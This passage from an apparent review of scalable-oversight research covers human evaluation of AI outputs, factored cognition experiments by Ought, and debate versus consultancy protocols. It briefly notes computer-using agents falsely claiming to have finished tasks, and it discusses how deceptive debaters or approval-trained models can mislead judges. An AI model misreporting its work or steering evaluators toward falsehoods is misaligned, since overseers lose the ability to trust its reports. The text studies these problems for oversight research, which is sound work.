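People agreed more when they compared than when they rated. When the researchers converted ratings into comparisons, two participants agreed 85% of the time on average. When participants compared directly, they agreed 95% of the time on pairs of captioned images and 90% of the time on captions of the same image. Many of the captioned images they compared differed widely in quality, so easy questions may account for part of the improvement. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment with human feedback on text, gives another practical reason to use comparisons. It dropped a one-to-ten rating scale because the researchers found it difficult to tell how well the raters were doing.

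Checking claims is a larger part of an evaluator's job when a result describes work the evaluator did not see. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, needed pass-or-fail labels for AI agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. An agent may report that it has finished a task when it has not, so evaluators read the whole record of each run, up to 100 steps, each with a screenshot, the agent's written reasoning and its action. Under a strict rule, they also failed any answer, even a correct one, that the agent had not obtained or verified through the computer. An assessment of the drug trial that reached the right conclusion by guessing would fail under the same rule.

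The evaluator also has to weigh criteria that may conflict. A reply can be helpful but untrue, or accurate but useless. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, told people to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could properly prefer one reply under the first instruction and another under the second, so part of what looks like a human preference comes from the instructions.

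Written guidelines help evaluators weigh the criteria the same way. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) gave people several criteria for a summary, including coverage. Coverage meant that a summary left out unimportant details and omitted nothing more important than what it included. That rule would help with the drug report only if the evaluator knew what the report contained. An evaluator who has read only the summary on page 2 can apply the rule conscientiously and still give the fluent assessment full marks.

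The evaluator's choice depends on the options available. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, asked people which of two chatbot replies was more helpful or more harmless, and treated "neutral" as an equally valid answer. People chose it in 31% of the helpfulness comparisons and 44% of the harmlessness ones. Ten people did both tasks, and those who often answered "neutral" in one tended to do so in the other (a correlation of 0.73). "Neutral" may therefore reflect the evaluator's habits as well as the replies. Islam and Song did not allow ties, which avoids this problem but forces people who see no difference to choose one.

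### Longer work needs more time and better-qualified people

An evaluation can take a few seconds or most of a quarter of an hour, depending on what people have to read and check.

| What people evaluated | Who evaluated it | Time per evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Two video clips of one or two seconds each (Christiano and colleagues) | Contractors with a short task description | 3 to 5 seconds |
| Two chatbot replies (He and colleagues) | Professional annotators with ten practice items | 56 to 57 seconds on average |
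| Two answers about long videos, with AI help (Islam and Song) | Crowd workers with a strong record on Amazon's marketplace | Medians of 7 to 11 minutes |
| One computer-use run of up to 100 steps (Sun and colleagues) | Graduate students in computer science | At most 14 minutes on average |

The figure for chatbot replies covers 21 evaluators on each of the two tasks, with 100 comparisons per person. It leaves out pauses longer than 30 seconds so that breaks don't count as work. But this also excludes a pause of 40 seconds spent thinking, so the real time may be somewhat longer. The researchers also limited the conversations to three to five turns to reduce the mental load.

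Explaining a choice takes much longer than making it. After the comparisons, the same evaluators watched a replay of their own screen and said aloud why they had made each choice. Each explanation took 4.6 minutes on average for helpfulness and 5.1 for harmlessness. A hundred comparisons take about an hour and a half without explanations and nine or ten hours with them. When language models predicted each person's choices from a sample of their past ones, adding the explanations raised accuracy from 50.1% to 53.7% for helpfulness, and from 48.9% to 50.5% for harmlessness. People may have constructed some of their reasons afterwards, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

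The 14-minute figure for computer use is the project's total of roughly 800 hours divided by the number of first readings. Three students independently labelled each of 1,128 runs, making 3,384 readings. The total also includes later reviews, so a first reading must have taken less than 14 minutes on average. Reviewers discarded 109 runs for quality problems, which left 1,019 labels, or about 47 minutes of human time per label.

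Evaluations that took more time also required more qualified evaluators. Sun and colleagues' students used the applications before labelling anything, to learn what the software could do. When the three disagreed, two senior reviewers with experience of computer-using agents examined the run together and decided. Islam and Song's workers needed at least 1,000 approved tasks, an approval rate of 95% and a qualification that Amazon grants to its best workers, but no specialist knowledge of the subject.

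Sometimes only the user is qualified to evaluate a reply. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared pairs of replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one reply in each pair drew on a profile of the user's life and preferences. An expert could check the facts in both replies but wouldn't know whether the user wanted another mention of their job.

None of these tasks is close in scale to assessing a 200-page report. Reading two short assessments of the drug trial might take five minutes, and looking up page 140 a few minutes more. But an evaluator who trusts neither assessment has to read the whole report, which is most of the work of writing an assessment. How much time evaluation saves therefore depends on how much the evaluator can safely leave unchecked.

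### Agreement since 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, people picked the best of four summaries of online posts. They made the same choice as one of the researchers 38% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported that labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, when guessing would have given 50%. Correcting for guessing, as kappa does, gives about 0.17 and 0.54. Stiennon and colleagues worked much more closely with their labellers, though the questions also differed.

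The researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of pairs, so disagreement did not simply mean that the labellers were careless. Agreement was about 80% when one summary came from a person and the other from a simple model, but about 65% when both came from the same well-trained model. This is a problem for training because, as a model improves, more of its results are similar in quality, and people agree least when comparing such results.

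Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but took three times the labour. When researchers discussed a pair with one another, they agreed about 95% of the time. Unlike a vote, discussion can bring out a fact that one person missed, but it can also let a confident colleague persuade the others of a mistake. Sun and colleagues chose discussion for their hard cases, as a hospital might in a case conference, and kept the first three readings independent.

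Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose the people who produced InstructGPT's training data, and those people agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without screening to check whether the results held for other people, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening may have selected people who noticed more, so the lower agreement alone does not show that screening made the data worse.

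More recent figures are higher for some tasks and lower for others. Minni and colleagues' participants agreed on 90% or more of their comparisons on average, and two of Sun and colleagues' students gave the same verdict on a computer-use run 83.3% of the time. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, found less agreement, although it recruited native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. Fifty people took a qualifying test in which they had to get nine of ten easy comparisons right, and the researchers kept 16. These 16 agreed 67.0% of the time on average, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across kinds of instruction. Because the material and scoring differ between studies, these figures do not show whether evaluators have become better or worse. The *HREF* result suggests that degrees and qualifying tests have not eliminated disagreement.

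People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 51 cases, or 68.0%. Some of the other 24 answers may have changed to "about the same" rather than to the opposite reply. Participants chose the same reply again 73.9% of the time when they had originally called it "much better" (46 comparisons), and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better" (29 comparisons). With so few comparisons, the gap could be due to chance, but the researchers still treated it as a reason to test their reward model only on the strong preferences.

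These repeats help put a reward model's accuracy in context. The model in that study predicted people's strong preferences correctly 72.8% of the time, which is close to the rate at which people repeated their own strong preferences three days later. The two figures come from different sets of comparisons, so they can't establish how much room for improvement is left. He and colleagues list the lack of repeated comparisons among their study's limitations, because repeats would have shown how accurately each person's choices could be predicted.

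The biggest change since the early studies is how developers use human labels. Stiennon and Ouyang's teams collected comparisons mainly to train reward models. Sun and colleagues used their 1,019 human labels to test AI evaluators, then built a training set of nearly 100,000 labelled runs without new human labelling. Islam and Song's workers checked 152 pairs to test whether an automatically built test could be trusted. Human evaluators label less of the material in projects like these, but each label has more influence because an error in the reference set can lead a developer to pick the wrong AI evaluator for everything else.

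### Attention and fatigue

Evaluators can click an answer without reading, so researchers plant questions that test whether they are paying attention. In the 2019 experiment on summaries, the contractor that supplied the workers estimated each person's reliability by mixing in items with known answers, which looked like ordinary ones at the start of training. Islam and Song made 10% of their items trivially easy and discarded the ratings of anyone who got one wrong. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of its 972 main comparisons, about 16%, because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour.

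These checks catch people who are not reading, but are much less likely to catch someone who reads carefully and is misled. The workers whose ratings Islam and Song kept had passed all 40 attention checks, yet 7% of those ratings favoured the worse answer. Stiennon and colleagues also tried leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers, but this did not help.

Asking for written reasons can slow people down more. Islam and Song required at least 20 words with each choice. Sun and colleagues required their students to write out their reasoning, partly to discourage snap decisions and partly to give senior reviewers something to examine when the students disagreed. Even then, a later review of 373 difficult runs found 18 with the wrong label. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, a second person often commented in detail on the first person's work, and the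 first could reply. This can correct a misunderstanding before it affects hundreds of labels, but it takes two people's time.

Researchers know less about fatigue. He and colleagues divided the work into batches of ten and let people stop after any batch, because explaining their choices took considerable mental effort. They did not use a workload questionnaire. The three-day repeats in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* show how stable people's preferences are, but not whether their judgment gets worse during a session. To measure that, a researcher could show the same pairs near the beginning and end of a long session and compare how often people choose the answer already known to be right.

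## The case for decomposition, and what it asks of the person who splits the question

Reading the whole drug report takes one person nearly seven hours. A hundred people could read two pages each and finish in four minutes, without needing to know what the whole report was about. The case for decomposition is that a group can solve a problem none of its members understands, as long as each piece is small enough for one person to get right.

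*Factored Cognition*, an outline of the non-profit Ought's research programme, makes the case for decomposition with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question in a field of physics they have never heard of, and will probably fail. Suppose they can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy is equally capable and also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that its answer arrives instantly. The copies add 25 hours of thinking. If each of them can call on 100 more copies, the next layer adds 2,500 hours, which is longer than a working year. Ought leaves open which tasks, if any, the person still couldn't do if the layers continued.

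Short tasks also suit machine learning. A developer can't record what goes on in a scientist's head over ten years, but can record thousands of people spending ten minutes on a small question, including everything they read and wrote. Ought knows of no other concrete way to turn thinking into training data. The record should also make mistakes easier to find, because people can retrace the steps that led to a bad answer.

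In principle, people answering small questions can carry out any computation. Ought (2018) describes a program that stores people's answers and reuses them when the same situation comes up. Its programmer, Derek Elkins, used it to work through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. The program could then work out every other expression by itself, using the stored answers. So if short tasks can't solve a problem, it is because nobody working in short tasks can come up with the right procedure.

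### One round of amplification

Suppose a model can already answer simple questions about a single page, because earlier rounds trained it on people's answers to such questions. The next round starts with a harder question: does this report support the claim that the drug prevents heart attacks? The report is too long to paste into the question, so the question contains a pointer, a link to the report that the recipient can open.

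The person begins by asking a copy of the model which events the trial counted as its outcome. The copy finds the definition and replies that the trial counted heart attacks, strokes and hospital admissions. The person now knows to ask how often each event occurred in each group. A second copy opens page 140 and reports, say, 40 heart attacks among 2,000 patients on the drug and 42 among 2,000 on a placebo, equal numbers of strokes, and far fewer hospital admissions on the drug. The person then asks whether chance could explain the difference between 40 and 42, and a third copy replies that it easily could. From these replies the person writes the answer: no, the drug kept people out of hospital but did not measurably reduce heart attacks.

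The developers then train the model to give this answer directly, without the three sub-questions. The separate model that imitates the person learns from the sub-questions they asked and how they combined the replies.

Once the model can assess a whole report in one step, the person can use copies of it to answer a harder question, such as whether the 12 published trials of the drug support the claim, perhaps by asking one sub-question per trial. Each copy can do more from round to round, while the amount of work the person does stays about the same.

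Mistakes carry over too, as they do in recursive reward modelling. If the person had never asked which events the trial counted, the model would have learned to answer yes, and nothing in the round would have corrected that answer.

### Splitting, answering and combining

The person who splits a question has to find sub-questions that are easier than the original and that together settle it. "Did patients on the drug do better?" is easy to answer, but the true answer, yes, leads to the wrong conclusion. A reviewer who doesn't know that trials can combine several outcomes might well ask it. Decomposition gives this reviewer some help that demonstration doesn't, because they can ask a sub-question about method. If they ask what could make a trial's headline result misleading, a helper with 15 minutes to look it up may point to combined outcomes. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) lists a similar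 strategy, in which participants always start by asking what procedure to use. But somebody still has to recognise a good procedure and carry it out.

The people who answer the sub-questions need to avoid guessing at context they don't have. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* gives an example from *Pride and Prejudice* where a man asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance. A model that saw only the passage summarised it as a marriage proposal, and a person who had never read the novel could easily make the same mistake. The person asking the question can prevent this by including the missing fact, but only if they know that it matters.

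Whoever combines the answers has to draw a conclusion from evidence they have not seen. They have to notice when two answers contradict each other and decide which answers are relevant to the question. In the drug example, they have to set aside the fall in hospital admissions, although it is real and large.

### How mistakes add up

A small tree shows why each piece has to be very reliable. The drug question has three sub-questions. Each of these could split into three more: "how often did each event occur?" becomes one question about heart attacks, one about strokes and one about hospital admissions. With the original question, that makes 13 steps. If every step has the same chance of being right, and mistakes are independent of one another, then

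P(every step is right) = (chance that one step is right)^(number of steps)

| Layers of sub-questions, three per question | Steps | All right, at 95% per step | All right, at 99% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 81% | 96% |
| 2 | 13 | 51% | 88% |
| 3 | 40 | 13% | 67% |
| 4 | 121 | 0.2% | 30% |

The same arithmetic makes long demonstrations hard to get right, but a tree grows much faster than a sequence. It somewhat overstates the risk, because not every mistake spoils the final answer and the person combining the replies may catch some of them.

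A group can also give each question to several people. If three people each have a 95% chance of being right and make mistakes independently, the majority is right 99.3% of the time, which raises the chance of getting all 40 steps right from 13% to 75%. Asking three people triples the work, and voting fails where people tend to make the same mistake. Ought's staff adopted this kind of voting after finding that even skilled, well-trained participants sometimes misread a question.

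### Smaller pieces can be easier to get right

Splitting a task may itself reduce mistakes. In *Break It Down* (2015), Cheng, Teevan and colleagues had 110 online workers each do one of three jobs, both whole and in pieces. Some added up ten prices on a receipt, all at once and one at a time with a running total. Others sorted seven lines of numbers, by dragging them into order and by comparing two at a time. The rest transcribed 30 seconds of speech, as one recording and as five short clips.

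People made fewer errors on all three jobs when they worked in pieces, and 77% preferred working that way. They also rated the pieces as 5.7% to 9.2% less work on the NASA-TLX questionnaire. But adding up a receipt took about 42 seconds longer in pieces. Transcription took about the same time either way, perhaps because people were already pausing a long recording to type it in parts. There was weaker evidence that interruptions slowed people down on whole tasks but not on pieces, since someone doing short pieces is usually near the end of one.

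The order of the pieces matters too. *Chain Reactions* (Cai, Iqbal and Teevan, 2016) found that people finished simple writing tasks faster when they had just done another of the same type. A participant who receives unrelated pieces of many different questions loses that advantage.

These experiments come close to a best case for decomposition. Cheng and colleagues chose tasks that split cleanly and decided how to split them. One person did all the pieces of a task, so they could remember the previous clip while typing the next one. The results support the idea that people answer small questions accurately, but no participant had to work out how to divide a task or pass it to a stranger.

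### Groups that split questions themselves

Ought ran experiments with both of these difficulties. In late 2018 it held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organisations. In most sessions, the participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Ought's software, Mosaic, showed each participant one question at a time, usually for 90 seconds. The participant could answer it or pass sub-questions to others.

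A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours. The sessions were too short for that, so participants finished only a few of the questions they tried. Ought was confident that participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice, and described the method as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". The 90-second limit also made people rush, so Ought came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters, which still keeps the pieces small.

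Participants also needed shared habits. One unsettled issue was whether someone who couldn't make good use of their time should return it to the group. Assigning questions to people was also harder than expected for a human manager, so Ought automated it. Ought also gave some participants, called oracles, the full text and unlimited time. The oracles answered the sub-questions that people could obviously split further, leaving the more informative ones to everyone else.

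Another project, Relay, had participants work in sequence instead of in a tree. They tackled puzzles from the website Project Euler, which require some mathematics and a short computer program. Each person had ten minutes with the problem, the shared notes and the code, then handed them to someone new. One person working alone would have needed roughly 20 to 90 minutes to solve one of these puzzles. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts at 40 problems, about 47 hours of work, and solved four of them.

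Some players spent their entire ten minutes reading what others had left. In the longest relay, 41 people worked on one problem in turn, and a mistake in a single line of code survived to the end. Players made more progress when the notes contained a clear, self-contained next step. On one problem about prime numbers, for example, the group needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Ought also found it helpful when players spent part of their turn simplifying the notes or writing tests for the code. People often needed several attempts to learn to do this instead of trying to solve as much as they could themselves.

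It is hard to tell how much of the failure came from dividing the work. Some participants couldn't have solved the problems even with unlimited time, and many were new to the game. Also, only 25 of the 40 problems were attempted five or more times. Ought regarded both projects as practice in running such experiments and drew no firm conclusion about factored cognition from them.

### Delegating to experts who may not be honest

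In March 2019 Ought stopped asking participants to produce answers by splitting questions, and had them split the task of evaluating answers instead. One reason was that producing an answer to any interesting question required extremely large trees of sub-questions. Another was that experts or AI systems can often already produce a good answer, but it is hard to know whether to trust it.

Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* illustrates the difficulty with the example of someone deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert advises against it because of the risk of complications, and another recommends it because it will save time and money over ten years. Both know more than the person asking and may care only about the payment or score they get for their answer. Waiting to see how the decision turns out might take years, and the person can't check the experts' reasoning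 without becoming an expert too.

They can still find a related question simple enough to check. Suppose they ask which factors people discuss in the ten most relevant posts on Reddit. One expert lists appearance, cost and the risk of complications, and another lists fraud and cancer. The person reads the posts and rewards the more accurate list. They do the same for the factors in the most recent clinical trial. With those two answers they can tell which of two longer lists of factors is better, then which comparison of surgery with glasses is better, and then which expert gave the better advice. Ought calls this factored evaluation. If experts expect a reward only for answers that pass such checks, they have a reason to give honest ones. For AI systems, factored evaluation amounts to a version of amplification in which the model learns from rewards instead of imitating an answer.

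In Ought's first test of the idea, participants had to work out what a critic thought of an album without reading the review. Each participant could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the review proposed different answers, one honestly and the other trying to mislead, although neither could misquote it. The participant had to choose between the answers and could ask up to six follow-up questions. The experts gave competing answers to each of these too, and a new participant chose between them in the same way.

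Ought hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played, but concluded that a few people with some background in probability and logic needed to work on them full time. The trees also grew too large again. In the most extreme case, 22 participants completed 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions over more than two months without reaching an answer. To keep the trees smaller, Ought had the two experts agree to explore only one path and defer to each other on the rest. Debate keeps its questions manageable in the same way. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that factored evaluation worked reliably on these reviews.

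### Checking arguments one step at a time

The next experiment gave participants a finished argument to check, so they no longer had to decide how to split the question. For each of 51 film reviews by Roger Ebert, Ought (2020) had an expert read the whole text and write a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with sub-claims, and each sub-claim with quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes that might undermine any step. The researchers analysed 49 of these arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

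Each participant saw one step without the rest of the argument. Some saw a sub-claim and its quotes, and estimated how likely the sub-claim was to be true. Others saw the main claim and its sub-claims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the sub-claims were. At least four people looked at each of the 207 steps. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument seemed valid.

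People who saw a claim with no argument gave a median estimate of 50%, whether the claim was true or false. With the full arguments, the method classified 69% of the claims correctly. It accepted 11 claims, ten of them true, but rejected the other 14 true ones. These rejections are to be expected, because the chance that at least one step fails grows with the number of steps. The arguments had about four steps on average, and if each step of a true claim had an 81% chance of passing, all of them would pass about 42% of the time, which is the share of true claims that the method accepted.

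The 69% figure is also favourable because Ought chose the rule for combining participants' estimates after seeing the data. The choice affected the result because participants disagreed widely about the same step. Under the most accurate rule, one very low estimate could be enough to reject a claim. Two other rules gave 59% and 55%, while rejecting every claim would have given 51%. Participants also tended to be too trusting, giving most steps more than a 50% chance of being valid even when the claim was false.

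Ought examined nine false claims that passed under one of these rules. In eight, participants had overlooked missing evidence. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. Its supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which the critic meant immature adults. Other details in the review made this clear, such as one character having graduated from college, but no short quote could convey it. An argument that quotes page 2 of the drug report could pass for the same reason, if the second expert had no space to explain why page 140 matters.

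True claims were rejected when the evidence for them was spread out. A critic may spend a paragraph describing scenes that show a film is good, without saying that it is, and no single sentence in the paragraph proves much. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments also contributed to eight of the 12 rejections Ought examined. The experts were Ought employees and chose claims that suited short arguments, so Ought did not expect the results to hold for claims in general.

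### Summarising a book in parts

OpenAI's book-summarisation project tested the method on a much larger task, with most of the splitting and answering automated. A simple algorithm divided each book into about 200 passages. A model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and usually reached a summary of the whole book after three layers of combining. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts at every layer. They saw only the text the model had to summarise, which above the bottom layer was made up of other summaries.

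Splitting the task saved labellers time. They needed over 12 hours on average to read a whole book and more than an hour to summarise it. Writing one summary in the tree took 10 to 15 minutes including reading, and so did a set of three comparisons. The human time behind 100,000 of these smaller examples would have been enough for an estimated 2,000 summaries of whole books at most. People also did not need to work on the whole tree, because a model trained only on the opening passages of books and the first layer above them did about as well on entire books as one trained on every layer.

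Two labellers read each of 40 new books in full and rated the summaries. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model-written summaries was better. On average, the best model's summaries were much worse than those written by people, though just over 5% of them scored six out of seven, a score that human summaries sometimes received. Many were more like lists of events than accounts of a story, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out his presidency.

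The whole-book summaries also got lower ratings than the summaries at any single layer, because mistakes lower down carried through to the top. Labellers could not catch these mistakes because they were told to compare a summary only with the text directly below it. If that text already described a dance as a marriage proposal, a summary that repeated the proposal counted as accurate. The researchers think letting labellers consult the original book might have helped. Labellers also agreed with each other less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so errors made the human feedback less consistent.

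A better split might not solve everything. The summary of an early passage in a mystery novel may leave out a detail that seems trivial until the last chapter. Resentment between two characters may build through dozens of remarks, each too minor for a chapter summary to include. Ought's participants had the same trouble when film critics implied their opinions instead of stating them. The drug report should be easier because its decisive evidence is in one table, and a single well-chosen question can find it.

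### Whether short tasks are a fair test

One objection to Ought's experiments is that they didn't give people the time they would normally have to learn. A student who reaches a hard exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook has already solved dozens of easier ones. A group of strangers with ten minutes each would have to put everything that student has learned into notes. If they fail, this may show only that ten minutes is too short to learn mathematics.

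Defenders of amplification largely accept this. They do not expect a small group to solve the hardest textbook exercises without extra help. A working system could use far larger trees, reuse stored answers and have models do most of the splitting. But they also have reasons to keep the tasks short, which makes examples easier to collect and prevents participants from building up knowledge that never appears in the record. Ought also favoured tests that would support a safety argument if they succeeded, even if failure would not show that factored cognition was impossible.

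This is a reasonable reply, but it means small experiments can do little to refute the hypothesis. It would be more informative to test whether groups do better with more layers when each person still reads the same amount. Ought wanted to show this with the film reviews. Arguments with sub-claims gave 69% accuracy, against 65% for arguments that went straight from the claim to quotes. The difference was too small to settle the question, and some participants who saw sub-claims had more text to read.

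### When models choose the split

Ought began training models to split questions in 2019, using GPT-2, an early language model. Its system divided questions such as "Which school that Sir Ernest Rutherford attended has the latest founding date?" into parts, looked up each part on Google and combined the results. It answered about 30% of them correctly.

For another set, people wrote out how they would estimate an unfamiliar number. To estimate the number of cells in a tiny species of frog, for example, they would divide the frog's volume by a cell's volume. The model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time, though a step can differ from a person's and still be sensible. Ought found that GPT-2 could learn from these examples only if people wrote them in a strict format, with separate entries for the question, each quantity and the final calculation. Anyone who supplies such examples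 therefore has to know how to split a question and how to write the split in a form that a model can use. Language models have improved greatly since GPT-2, so these success rates are now mainly of historical interest.

By 2022, Ought was teaching programmers to write code that splits a question into smaller ones. Its tutorial, the *Factored Cognition* primer, calls these programs recipes. A recipe for assessing drug trials might instruct a language model to list the events a trial counted, find the numbers for each and compare them with the claim. One person can write the recipe once and use it on thousands of reports. Ought wanted people to supervise the reasoning at each step, as well as or instead of the final result.

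People then have to write the recipes, or check the ones that models write, and inspect some of the steps. A wrong number in a step is fairly easy to spot because the checker can compare it with the table, but a missing step is harder to spot because there is nothing to compare. If the recipe has no step for finding out which events the trial counted, every answer in it can be correct and the conclusion still wrong. In the false claims they let through, Ought's participants most often overlooked missing evidence of this sort.

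## The case for debate, and what it asks of the judge

Someone checking a recipe can easily miss a question that nobody asked, but in a debate an opponent has a reason to ask it. If one debater defends the drug company's claim by quoting the summary on page 2, the other can win by showing what the summary leaves out, so they have good reason to search the rest of the report. The judge only has to follow the argument once someone has made it. A judge who would never have found page 140 can understand what it shows in a minute.

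The case for debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. If they are, a debater who wants to win will avoid any claim that an equally well-informed opponent could show to be false, and the safest way to do that is to tell the truth. The judge can also learn from a debater's silence, which isn't possible with a lone adviser. When one debater says that the trial counted strokes and the other, who has the same report, doesn't object, the claim is probably true even if neither quotes the report.

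Courts use a system similar to debate, and its critics complain that the more skilful or better-funded advocate tends to win. Michael and colleagues, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, reply that two copies of one AI model would be evenly matched. They leave open whether hearing two opposing accounts of the facts reliably leads a judge to the truth.

### A debate from the judge's seat

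Michael and colleagues published transcripts that show what judging involves. One concerns "The Cool War", a science fiction story in which a Soviet spy called Pashkov sells weapons to two Cubans. The judge, who had not read the story, had to decide whether Pashkov wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats (answer A) or wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans (answer B).

Before hearing any argument, the judge assigned each answer a prior probability of 50%. The debaters then wrote their opening statements at the same time, so that neither could frame the question for the other and the dishonest debater had to commit to an argument without seeing the honest one's case. Each statement could have up to 750 characters, including 250 of quotation. The software highlighted words copied exactly from the story, so the judge knew they were genuine, and listed the quotations beside the debate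 in the order they appeared in the story.

Debater A quoted a passage in which the police find the weapons and the Cubans complain that "a fat little Russian" framed them. Debater B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moved to 70% for B, partly because they thought A's evidence had not mentioned weapons. The judge asked A whether the fat little Russian was Pashkov, and asked B for the rest of the conversation. Both debaters could see the questions and the new probabilities.

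From the second round on, the debaters took turns, but the judge saw their replies together, because dishonest debaters often take longer to write and the delay could have shown the judge which debater was dishonest. A pointed out that the first quotation did mention weapons. The judge apologised, moved to 60% for A, and asked how the sale had led to the arrest. A answered with a line in which Pashkov, having taken an invoice from the Cubans, leaves it in a stolen car. B was still quoting the sale. The judge stopped there with 99% on A, whose answer was correct.

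B's quotation was genuine and appeared to state a motive. The judge set it aside because A's evidence came later in the story and B had not contested that evidence. The judge could check both points without knowing the plot, but had to read closely enough to notice what B had failed to answer, and had to admit an earlier misreading.

Judges also have to decide how to treat a debater they catch lying. Irving and colleagues originally proposed voting against that debater automatically. Michael and colleagues asked judges only for the probability of each answer, because honest debaters sometimes misread the story, and at least one lied on purpose, believing it would help.

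### The same question with one adviser

In consultancy, the judge hears from a single expert, the consultant, who has no opponent and has to defend the wrong answer half the time. The judge doesn't know whether the consultant is defending the right answer or the wrong one. The consultant can write twice as much per round as a single debater, so the judge gets the same amount of text as in a debate.

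Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of training on human evaluation. If evaluators can't tell a true answer from one that sounds true, a model trained for their approval may end up arguing for falsehoods, and in consultancy the consultant must do so half the time. An ordinary AI assistant may be right much more than half the time, so a win over consultancy doesn't show that debate would beat one.

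The consultant on "The Cool War" had to argue for the wrong answer. The judge seemed suspicious throughout, demanding exact quotations, asking for the story's opening and closing lines, and asking what a dishonest debater would say for the other side. The consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest but called it unconvincing as evidence. The consultant also quoted the passage where Pashkov pockets the invoice, but never the one where he plants it. After 11 speeches the judge gave up, assigned a 60% probability to the wrong answer, and remarked that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

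The researchers chose these transcripts to make a point, so they are only illustrations, but they show why it is hard to question a single consultant. Honest and dishonest consultants can both say that nothing in the story supports the other side, and the judge can't check. In feedback sessions, participants advised one another to ask for random passages and to put the opposing account to the consultant directly. They also warned judges not to trust a consultant just for answering their questions.

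### What another round is worth

Judges could end a session after any round, and their score depended on both accuracy and speed:

Judge's score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge chose to continue)

A judge who is immediately certain of the right answer scores 0, the maximum. A judge who gives that answer a 50% probability scores −1, while 25% scores −2 and 1% scores −6.6. A judge therefore loses far more points for a confident mistake than for a doubtful one.

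Judges do best on average by reporting what they believe. Suppose a judge believes one answer has an 80% chance of being right. If they report 80%, their expected score is 0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2), or −0.72. If they exaggerate and report 99%, they gain a little when they are right but lose so much when they are wrong that their expected score falls to −1.34.

A judge can use the same calculation to decide when to continue. Suppose the judge in the drug debate is 80% sure the company's claim fails. The second debater has just quoted page 140, and the first has not replied. Stopping now has an expected score of −0.72. The judge thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the reply will be weak, which would leave them 95% sure, and a one-third chance that it will bring them back to 50%. (These average to 80%, as they should, because a judge who expects to become more confident on average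 ought to be more confident already.) The expected score is −0.29 in the first case and −1 in the second, which averages −0.52. Subtracting 0.05 for the extra round gives −0.57, which is still better than −0.72, so the judge should hear the reply.

If the judge instead expects the debaters to repeat themselves, another round might move the judge only five points up or down, with equal probability. The average score is then −0.71 before the penalty and −0.76 after it, so the judge should stop.

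Without a penalty, a debate could continue until the debaters had revealed the whole story, and the judge would no longer depend on them. The researchers set the penalty at 0.05 so that a judge who is 90% sure would gain from another round even if it raised their confidence by only two percentage points. Judges still often stopped too early. Their score counted only towards a leaderboard and did not affect their hourly wage. The researchers suspect that the effort of judging another round, which the formula left out, discouraged them from continuing.

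### Short arguments that did not help

Debate's early results on stories like this one were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used passages from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Fourteen freelance writers read the passages and argued for either a right or a wrong answer. Each argument was limited to 500 characters and came with one to three short extracts. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, so they had a reason to be persuasive even when arguing for a wrong one.

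The 194 judges were crowd workers who had 90 seconds to look at the passage and choose between two answers. Some saw only the passage, some also saw the extracts for both answers, and some saw the extracts and the arguments. The extracts made judges more accurate, and those who saw them without the arguments did best.

Judges may have barely read the arguments. Two arguments could total 1,000 characters, which takes most people over half a minute to read. Yet judges who had them took a median of 57 seconds, compared with 54 for those with only the extracts. But in a survey afterwards, judges who said they read the arguments were no more accurate with them than judges who said they ignored them. A quarter of those surveyed said they mistrusted the arguments. The researchers also pointed out that the writers worked independently, so nobody exposed the flaws in the opposing argument.

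Parrish and colleagues tested that explanation in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) by adding a round of counter-arguments. Judges performed about equally well with or without the arguments, and the group concluded that debate was not a helpful format for such questions.

### Longer debates with practised debaters

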